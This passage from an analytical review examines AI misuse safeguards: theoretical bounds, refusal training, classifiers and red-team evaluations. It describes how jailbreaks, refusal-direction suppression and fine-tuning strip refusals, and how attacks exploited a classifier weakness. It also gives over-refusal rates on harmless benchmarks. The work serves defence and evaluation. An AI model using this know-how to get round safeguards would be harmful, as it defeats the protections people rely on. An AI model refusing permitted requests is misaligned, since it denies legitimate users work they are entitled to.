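Suppose a refusal is worth nothing to the legitimate user or the attacker. General advice on protection is worth 0.4 to the legitimate user and 0.1 to the attacker, an explanation of the flaw 0.7 and 0.3, and a complete working attack 1.0 and 0.95. These values are invented, but the set of responses follows the paper's own example. To reach q = 0.55 for the legitimate user, the developer does best to give the advice half the time and the explanation the other half, which gives the attacker 0.2. To reach q = 1, the developer has to release the working attack, which gives the attacker 0.95.

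The theorem applies when an attacker can make the same request as a legitimate user, claim the same purpose and give the same replies to any follow-up questions. Under that condition, the smallest worst-case help R(q) that any safeguard can achieve is

R(q) = Γ(q)

An attacker who behaves exactly like a legitimate user gets the same responses from the safeguard, and so receives at least Γ(q). The developer can limit the attacker to Γ(q) by ignoring the conversation and drawing answers from the best mix, so asking more questions doesn't improve the guarantee.

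If every useful answer is of some use to an attacker, then Γ(q) ≥ ρq, where ρ is the smallest ratio of attacker value to legitimate value on the menu (0.25 in the example), so Γ(q) is positive for every q above zero. A developer can therefore achieve any two of these goals, but not all three: provide useful answers worth at least q, limit attackers to less help than Γ(q), and keep access open to people without credentials.

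The theorem doesn't show that the unavoidable help is large, and help doesn't always lead to harm, since most people who could misuse an answer never do. According to the paper, measuring ρ would require evaluating the possible answers for each kind of task. The trilemma also disappears where an answer has no legitimate use, because refusing then takes nothing from legitimate users. If attackers can only partly imitate legitimate users, the minimum falls by at most δ, a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the two kinds of behaviour look.

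The theorem still holds when attackers split a task across many sessions. If they can copy a legitimate user's behaviour throughout, the minimum amounts of help they get in each session add up, even when the safeguard has a full record of what happened before.

The remaining option is to ask for evidence that attackers cannot copy, such as a verified professional role. Let β be the most help the developer is willing to give attackers, d the extent to which the credential separates legitimate from malicious use, and η the remaining difference between an attacker's behaviour and a perfect copy. A guarantee requires

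β + d + η ≥ Γ(q)

If Γ(q) = 0.3, β = 0.05 and copying is perfect, d must be at least 0.25. The credential must then predict the actual use with a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + d)/2, or 62.5% (guessing would give 50%). This accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. To avoid helping attackers at all, a developer would have to give useful answers only to people with credentials that no attacker has, but authorised people sometimes misuse their access.

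By the same reasoning, a typed statement that the person in an intimate image consented is weak evidence, since anyone can type it. A verified statement from that person would be much harder to copy.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

Despite these limits, some guarantees are possible. Emde and colleagues developed domain certification for services with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that answers only health questions. Their method, VALID, uses a capable language model L and a smaller guide model G. The developer trains the guide only on texts from the permitted domain and never shows it the user's prompt.

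When a user enters a prompt x, L proposes an answer y with N tokens. The system compares how probable L and G find the answer and accepts it if

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ k · N

where k is a threshold that the developer sets. If the guide finds the text much less probable than L does, the system rejects the answer and tries again, up to T times, before it abstains. For every possible prompt x, the probability that the complete system M gives the answer y satisfies

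M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The system can return y only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and T attempts can raise the chance of getting y by at most a factor of T. The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so no current or future jailbreak can push the probability above the bound.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with a permitted answer, from inside the domain, and a forbidden one, from outside it. L gives each token in both answers a probability of 0.1, while the guide G gives each token 0.05 in the permitted answer and 0.01 in the forbidden one. L's probability per token is therefore 2 times the guide's for the permitted answer and 10 times for the forbidden one. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 1 and about 3.3, so a threshold of k = 2 accepts the first answer and rejects the second. If the forbidden answer has 20 tokens, then G(y) = 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. With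 T = 1, the bound is 2⁴⁰ · 10⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

That guarantee is very strong for one text, but a forbidden topic includes a vast number of texts. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden 20-token answers gives 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times the guide's total probability of writing any of them, so the sum is informative only if that probability is below about one in a trillion. For 200-token answers with the same threshold, the factor grows to about 10¹²⁰. Emde and colleagues therefore certify the worst single text in a finite collection of forbidden examples. Such a certificate suits a protected song lyric, which has a fixed wording, much better than it suits dangerous knowledge.

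The method also reduces flexibility. Emde and colleagues tested it on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions, domains with fairly recognisable language. A general assistant is not limited to such a narrow domain, and a guide that had learned all of medicine would probably give some dangerous medical texts a high probability. A stricter threshold lowers the bound but makes the system reject more permitted answers.

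### Using agreement between several models

Consensus sampling, which Kalai and colleagues introduced, doesn't require anyone to define the permitted domain or the unsafe outputs. It combines k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. The system chooses a model at random and draws an answer y from it. It then asks all k models for the probability they give to y and accepts the answer with probability

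(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

An answer that only one model finds likely has little chance of acceptance. If the system accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

For a small example, take two safe models and one that an adversary controls, so k = 3 and s = 2. There are two harmless answers and an unsafe one:

| Answer | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Adversary's model | Chance of acceptance once drawn |
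|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 60% |
| Harmless B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0 | 60% |
| Unsafe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 3% |

Using a randomly chosen model's answer would produce the unsafe answer 34% of the time. With one round of consensus sampling, the user gets the unsafe answer 1% of the time and no answer 59.5% of the time. With five rounds, the user gets no answer only 7% of the time, but gets the unsafe answer 2.3% of the time.

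In general, for every set U of unsafe outputs, the probability q(U) that the system returns one of them satisfies

q(U) ≤ R · (average of the s lowest values of p_i(U))

where p_i(U) is the probability that model i produces an unsafe output. In the example, five rounds give a bound of 5 × 1% = 5%, comfortably above the actual 2.3%. The system is never more than R times as risky as the average of its s safest models, even if the other models are hostile.

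How often the method abstains depends on how much the safe models agree. Kalai and colleagues measure this agreement as overlap, which is the smallest probability any safe model gives each answer, summed over all answers. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. It takes 44 rounds to bring that bound below 1%, which allows a risk up to 44 times that of the safe models. This is acceptable if the safe models fail once in a billion answers, but not if they fail once in a hundred, because the risk could then reach 44%.

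Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator that builds pictures from discrete tokens. For each of 30 prompts, one of three sources secretly encoded an invented credit card number in the picture. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture, though with only 30 prompts the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check with a deliberately simple adversary.

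The method has trouble with long texts because two harmless models may phrase the same answer differently, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with length. It also offers little protection against a jailbreak that works on many models, because models that are normally safe become unsafe for that prompt. Kalai and colleagues consider it better suited to hidden backdoors, which an adversary would have to plant in several models. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk builds up over repeated use.

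*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called reliable consensus sampling, which always gives an answer. If all R rounds fail, it picks one of the rejected candidates. The risk is then at most

R · μ(U) + (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ(U)

where μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models, Z is the chance of accepting an answer in one round, and ρ(U) is the chance that the final pick is unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible, but this requires a lot of overlap or many rounds. In the three-model example, Z is 0.405, so three rounds all fail 21% of the time. The rule for the final pick would then choose the unsafe answer in more than half of those cases, because it favours the candidate to which the adversary's model gives a probability of 1. The paper reports better safety and usefulness in its experiments, but the example shows how much protection a system can lose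 when it is not allowed to abstain.

### A bound for one kind of use

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use a statistical method called conformal analysis to limit a system's average risk. A guardrail model, which is a kind of classifier, checks an answer while the language model is writing it. When it flags a statement, the system goes back and writes that statement again. The developer runs this system on a set of calibration prompts and records a risk score for each answer:

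R_G(x, y) = 1 − G("safe" | x, y)

where G("safe" | x, y) is the guardrail's estimate that the answer y to the prompt x is safe. From the average score and the number of prompts, Kang and colleagues calculate an upper limit r̂ such that

P(risk ≤ r̂) ≥ 1 − δ

Here the risk is the average score to expect on new prompts, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 1,000 calibration prompts, an average score of 2% and δ = 5%, the limit is just over 3%. If the average score is zero, the limit is about 0.3%, which matches the rule of three for 1,000 tests without a failure. A developer can also start with a tolerable risk and look for system settings that meet it.

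This guarantee works for general assistants and doesn't require several models, but it depends on the guardrail scoring outputs correctly. If the guardrail scores a disguised weapons recipe as safe, the recipe adds almost nothing to the measured risk. Because the limit applies to an average, some prompts can also fail every time.

The mathematics also requires calibration prompts and later prompts to be exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing the statistics. This is reasonable if the developer draws the calibration prompts at random from ordinary traffic and the traffic stays the same. It stops being true when users switch to another language or start sharing a new jailbreak. The developer then has to collect new examples and recalculate the limit, and until then the old limit is not guaranteed to hold for the new prompts.

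## How reliable is training a model to refuse?

Refusal training guarantees no upper limit on the chance of prohibited output that holds for every prompt, so only testing can show how often it fails. Developers of general assistants use it anyway because it works on any subject the training examples cover and needs no separate program to check each answer.

### From sample refusals to reasoning about a policy

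The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prohibited requests, writes a refusal for each, and continues training the model on the pairs. For a request x and a refusal y, training lowers the loss

L = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

This training uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, on different text. A small amount can have a large effect. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 such pairs, five times over. The training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors and cut the share of harmful test questions that led to a harmful answer from 60.4% to 0.8%.

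Developers also use preference training, which raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse one. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. In a common version, group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose one of four answers to a prohibited request is a refusal with a score of 1, and the other three score 0. The average is 0.25, so the refusal gets a weight of +0.75 and the others −0.25 each, before rescaling. If all four answers are refusals, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

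A model rewarded only for refusing would learn to refuse everything. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) therefore also scores answers to harmless prompts, using the average of a score for helpfulness and a score for not refusing.

Newer methods train the model to reason about a written policy before it answers. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, the developer shows the model the policy while it reasons about a request, keeps the good examples, and trains the model to reason the same way without seeing the policy. *SAVeR²* (2026) fine-tunes the model on reasoning that considers safety, selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, and then applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Moderate difficulty probably helps because a prompt that the model always or never gets right doesn't produce both right and wrong answers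 to compare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "safe completions", meaning whether the answer breaks policy rather than whether the model declined. A model can pass by giving only the permitted part of an answer. OpenAI also has other models write prompts meant to defeat Astra's refusals, and uses those prompts in training.

### Why the knowledge stays

None of these methods rewards a model for forgetting prohibited content. Once a refusal is very probable, the loss is close to zero, so training does little to change anything else in the weights.

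The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, which indicates that refusal training had not removed the knowledge.

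The experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their model began as Qwen-32B-instruct, which gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful questions. After another team trained it to reason through problems at length, it gave harmful answers to 60.4%. This training is unlikely to have taught the model much about the harmful subjects, so it probably weakened the refusals and exposed information already in the model.

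A model may answer a request that it represents internally as harmful. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites 2025 research which found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a simple linear test on a model's internal vectors at certain marker tokens could still detect harm deep into an answer, and proposes using this signal to trigger a refusal partway through the answer.

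### Shallow refusals

In 2024, Qi and colleagues compared models before and after refusal training, one token position at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p_trained(i) · log [p_trained(i) / p_base(i)]

D is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for the next token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the base model starts with a refusal 5% of the time and the trained model 95% of the time. D is then about 2.65. If the models give one of the tokens probabilities of 55% and 60% at a later position, D is only about 0.005 there. *ShallowDefend* (2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern, with nearly all of the difference in the first few tokens. Refusal training had done little to stop the rest of an answer once it had opened without a refusal.

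*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why refusal training mainly changes the first tokens of a reply. People tend to refuse at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. The penalty for drifting from the earlier model also discourages larger changes. The first tokens strongly influence everything after them, so changing them is usually enough. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that an answer can still turn harmful after starting with a refusal, so training a longer refusal would not solve the problem by itself.

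Researchers have had some success at making refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which trains models in stages, measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer:

δ(t) = log p_before(y_t) − log p_after(y_t)

Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged method made a typical unsafe token about 8,100 times less likely than before training, while ordinary training made it about 27 times less likely (averages of 9.0 and 3.3 in natural logarithms). *FalseReject* (2025) also found that training on structured reasoning changed the model's probabilities well beyond the first five tokens.

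*ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before replying. This spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment, and the paper concludes that it removes the single weak point. That conclusion seems too strong, because when the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply changed too. Training did make the reply itself more resistant, but its safety still depends a good deal on that one decision.

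The wording of refusals has also become less uniform. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical, while newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons. Jordan counted refusals with a program that looks for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply, and with two judge models that read the whole reply. The program counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals and the judges 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the program counted 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. The opening words therefore don't reliably predict whether these models will refuse. These results don't measure how well refusal behavior in the later tokens would withstand an attack, which is hard for outsiders to measure without the weights.

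### The refusal direction

Another 2024 finding concerned the model's latent space. Arditi and colleagues averaged the internal vectors for prompts that a model refused, did the same for prompts it answered, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average vector (refused) − average vector (answered)

The result is a direction in latent space. Strengthening it made models refuse, and suppressing it made them comply. Researchers still use this method, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

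Refusal depends on more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal and found cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested, all from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every direction made by mixing a few basic directions without negative weights, and each of these mixtures controls refusal. Five dimensions are still very few in a space that can have 4,096, so anyone who can edit the model has only a small part of that space to target.

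### How often do current models refuse?

Direct requests for prohibited content rarely succeed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and four other recent Claude models with plainly harmful prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas, according to its July 2026 system card for Opus 5. Through the programming interface (API), with no added instructions, 96.34% of Opus 5's responses were harmless. The other four models scored between 96.65% and 97.46%. On Anthropic's consumer service, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Opus 5 reached 98.54%. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in production.

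A rate of 96.34% means that about one request in 27 still gets some harmful help, though the average covers subjects of very different severity. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Opus 5 and the company's other recent models to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave too much practical detail. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported a rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, but the company has since changed its tests, so the figures don't show a clear trend over time.

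Responding appropriately is harder in longer conversations. Anthropic had another model play users who gradually steer towards something harmful, and counted the conversations in which Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout. On child safety, Opus 5's responses to single harmful requests were all harmless, but it handled only 86% of the longer conversations appropriately. On suicide and self-harm, the rates were 99.28% for single requests and 69% for longer conversations. The two measures aren't equivalent, because a long conversation gives the model more chances to fail and an unhelpful reply to someone in distress can also count as a failure. With the consumer system prompt, the rates for longer conversations rose to 99% on child safety and 90% on suicide and self-harm. Failures across several subjects were concentrated in requests whose framing looked innocent.

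Refusals can also depend on what the model has just refused. Jordan asked nine models harmless but touchy questions, such as which institution of a given kind is the worst at admitting mistakes. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly, and 65.8% of the time when first asked a larger version of the same request, which it usually refused. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. None of the models became significantly more compliant when Jordan tried this on requests they had refused in public benchmarks, so the experiment isn't evidence of a jailbreak. But it does mean that a refusal rate measured on isolated prompts may not hold in conversation.

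Training has quickly become more effective against deliberate attacks. In a September 2026 post about preparing Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement because, according to OpenAI's card, the company designed the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to break earlier models, though half of them came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training.

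Even at a refusal rate of 91.5%, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave a similar overall rate in November 2025, with skilled attackers getting past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

These cards no longer describe the newest models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 that month.

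### How long does it take to break them?

AISI measures protection by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls this a rough measure, but it allows comparisons that refusal rates don't. His team needed about ten minutes for one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

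The differences between subjects are nearly as large. Getting past the same model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Refusal training alone doesn't account for the longer times, because some companies also surround the model with classifiers, often specifically for biology. The ten-minute figure for other subjects is therefore probably closer to what refusal training achieves by itself. Davies attributes the progress to targeted investment rather than to more intelligent models. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). He also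 expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals by fine-tuning it. According to the summary published with Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed-weight ones. AISI found that attacks on open-weight models took about as long as attacks on poorly defended closed-weight models.

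A model's behaviour at release is weak evidence of how reliable its refusal training is. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) compared models on 166 prompts of kinds that leading models usually refuse. In most categories, a higher score meant fewer refusals. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b were among the strictest, scoring 4.8 and 5.6, while the company's closed-weight GPT-5 scored 11.3. Hermes 4, in its reasoning mode, scored 57.1.

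### Refusing harmless requests

In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The system prompt that made it safer on the consumer service raised this rate to 0.47%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 0.59% to 1.54%. These rates are all low, but refusal rates are much higher on harder tests.

In August 2026, Jordan ran five public benchmarks on six models through their ordinary APIs. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests, and the other three contain harmless requests that can look dangerous. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one.

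| Model | HarmBench (harmful) | StrongREJECT (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.7% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.2% | 82.1% | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.2% | 97.4% | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 97.4% | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
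| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.2% | 94.9% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The table counts only refusals that the model wrote itself. For Opus 5, a classifier stopped another 34.6% of the HarmBench requests. A model can also respond safely without refusing, so a missing refusal doesn't necessarily mean a harmful answer.

Current models rarely fail XSTest, an older benchmark, but OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject still show differences between them. These benchmarks use prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, so Haiku 4.5's 45% refusal rate doesn't predict how often it would refuse ordinary requests. The rates matter most to people who regularly write such prompts for work, such as security researchers and toxicologists.

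Haiku 4.5 refused the most requests of both kinds, which suggests that a developer can prevent harmful answers by making the model more cautious in general. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar tradeoff for coding requests related to cybersecurity. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

But models that refuse the same share of harmful requests can differ in how many harmless ones they refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini both refused 97.4% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, but Gemini refused about ten percentage points fewer of the harmless prompts in FalseReject. OpenAI says Astra handles more harmful requests safely than its predecessors and is more helpful on legitimate ones. It also trained Astra to be stricter with users flagged as potentially high-risk, which spares other users some mistaken refusals.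 In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an independent index that measures how often models comply with harmful requests, how often they refuse harmless ones, and whether their refusals hold under common attacks.

Whether current models refuse a request also depends on what it would produce, not only on its subject. Jordan took 265 requests from outside the harmful benchmarks, all for usable material that models had sometimes refused to provide, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then always complied with 263. A legitimate user can often learn about a subject by asking for an explanation, but someone who needs the working material may still be refused.

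### The safety tax

Refusal training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *SAVeR²* defines the change in reasoning performance as

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards. If Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the safety tax.

Huang and colleagues named the phenomenon. They trained s1.1-32B, the reasoning model made from Qwen-32B-instruct, on one of two sets of 1,000 examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with short, fixed reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning about each request. AIME24 and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests doctoral-level science.

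| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it cut average accuracy by 31 percentage points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Five rounds of training on the same short piece of reasoning probably taught it to stop reasoning early. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. The ten-point drop on AIME24 represents only three answers, because the test has 30 problems.

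The loss in capability differed a lot between models. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15 points with DirectRefusal but only one with SafeChain. However, SafeChain reduced its harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes. There are good reasons to doubt that the loss is inevitable. The SafeChain paper reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks, though Huang and colleagues found losses for s1.1-32B on all three of their benchmarks. The DeepSeek model's loss may have been small because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they probably resembled what the smaller one would have written anyway.

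*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this explanation by rewriting safety examples to match the style of the model being trained. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the DirectRefusal dataset and by 21.2% for another dataset, R1-ACT, while the models stayed about as safe. The further the training examples were from the model's own way of writing, the more reasoning ability it lost. Much of the loss that Huang and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from training on unfamiliar text, which a developer can avoid without giving up the refusals.

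## How well do classifiers around a model work, and what do they block by mistake?

A classifier leaves the model's weights alone, so it doesn't change the answers to requests it lets through. Refusal training changes the weights, which is why it can make the model worse at reasoning. A classifier's drawbacks are the computing power needed to check every exchange and the permitted requests it blocks. A perfect filter is provably impossible for some policies, but developers can measure how often a given classifier fails. The best ones now fail rarely unless someone works hard to defeat them.

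### From a score to a decision

A classifier usually gives a text or an image a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system acts on it. A lower threshold catches more prohibited content but also blocks more permitted content, so a classifier's false positive rate depends on the threshold. OpenAI, for example, offers developers a free moderation model that accepts text and images. It returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

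The classifier also needs a definition of what the policy forbids. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what is and isn't allowed, and trains its classifiers on synthetic examples that follow those rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the written policy as input and reason about each item, so a developer can in principle change the policy without training anything. OpenAI tested them on two sets of labelled text using the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) with recall R (the share of prohibited items that get flagged):

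F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The larger model scored 82.9% on one set and 79.3% on the other. A classifier would score 80% if it missed one in five prohibited items and one in five of its flags were wrong. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. It also says that reasoning about a policy can take a lot of time and computing power. That is a serious drawback for a system that has to check every request.

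### Prompts, answers and internal activations

A prompt classifier scores a request before the model starts to answer. It can block a request using little compute, but it can't take the answer into account. A streaming output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. An exchange classifier scores the prompt first, then scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt.

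All of these are separate models that process the text a second time. A probe avoids most of that work by using the internal vectors that the generating model has already computed. In the version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, the probe estimates at each token t the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the internal vector at that token, or the vectors from several layers joined end to end. Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the classifier needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model needs billions.

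A single odd token can easily make such a simple test give a wrong result, so Cunningham and colleagues average the value inside σ over a sliding window of tokens during training. Suppose nine tokens in a ten-token window have a value of −4 and one has a value of 6. The odd token alone would give a probability of 99.8%, while the average of −3 gives about 5%.

Training a probe is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with innocent sentences, and a probe trained to flag every token in it would learn to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight in training to the tokens that best reveal the harm, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and change its estimate later.

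Developers can chain two classifiers so that the first uses little compute and checks every exchange, while the second uses more compute and checks only what the first flags. The first can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. But a harmful exchange that the first classifier passes never reaches the second, so the developer has to set the first classifier's threshold for flagging low.

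### Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, paired a prompt classifier with a classifier that scored only the output. They increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of requests in production. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, say the extra computation and refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

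The design also had a weakness, since neither classifier judged the prompt and the answer together. Later attacks exploited this, but they also made the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in a difficult science test correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. A model this inaccurate would be of little use to someone who wants reliable weapons instructions. Still, the gap between the two attacks suggests that others might reduce accuracy less, and the jailbreaks AISI found in its own tests left answers almost as accurate as before.

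Anthropic then tried an exchange classifier, followed by a two-stage chain of exchange classifiers. It paid testers to look for universal jailbreaks using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of details. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five of the eight questions each contained at least half as many of the listed details as an unprotected model would give.

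| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost (earlier design = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | about 1.5 |
| Two-stage chain | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | about 0.28 |

The exchange classifier appears to be about twice as hard to break as the earlier design, but this estimate rests on two discoveries. If the two designs were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The time testers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the earlier design got at least half the detail on all eight questions, taking 27 hours on average by the testers' own count. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

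The two-stage chain saves money because its first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on only about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the chain costs 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and 77% of that is spent on the first stage. Much of the remaining saving comes from newer, more efficient classifier models.

The final system uses a probe as the first stage. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier, since the two tend to detect different signs of harm. The system needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, an intermediate Anthropic design that used more computation than the earlier one. Compared with the earlier design, it needs about a twenty-seventh. If the 23% overhead of the 2025 system also applied to that earlier design, the final system would add a little under 1% to the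 computation needed to run the model. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic also changed the model that the classifiers protect.

The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic measured this in a shadow deployment, where classifiers score real traffic without blocking it, so the figure is the share of requests that the system would have refused, including any it flagged correctly.

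Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. None found an attack that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a good result, but the test was easier to pass than the one for the earlier systems, where an attack counted as successful if it got half that detail. The result doesn't rule out an attack that gets moderately detailed answers to all eight questions.

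The two-stage chain without probes had also met this standard in the paid testing programme, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Automated attacks have since beaten other strong classifiers.

### Tests by outsiders

Companies that test their own safeguards choose the questions and the standard, so independent comparisons are valuable even when they are less thorough. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report draws on evaluations of more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. The change from ten minutes to over seven hours described earlier is a 40-fold rise in expert effort, but AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested.

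The 40-fold figure compares two models on certain kinds of malicious request, so it is evidence of what a determined developer can achieve, not of how fast the industry is improving. Seven hours of expert work would discourage a casual user, but probably not an organised group that could reuse the result many times.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, built a program that recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models under the same conditions. The estimates assume the attacker has the same program.

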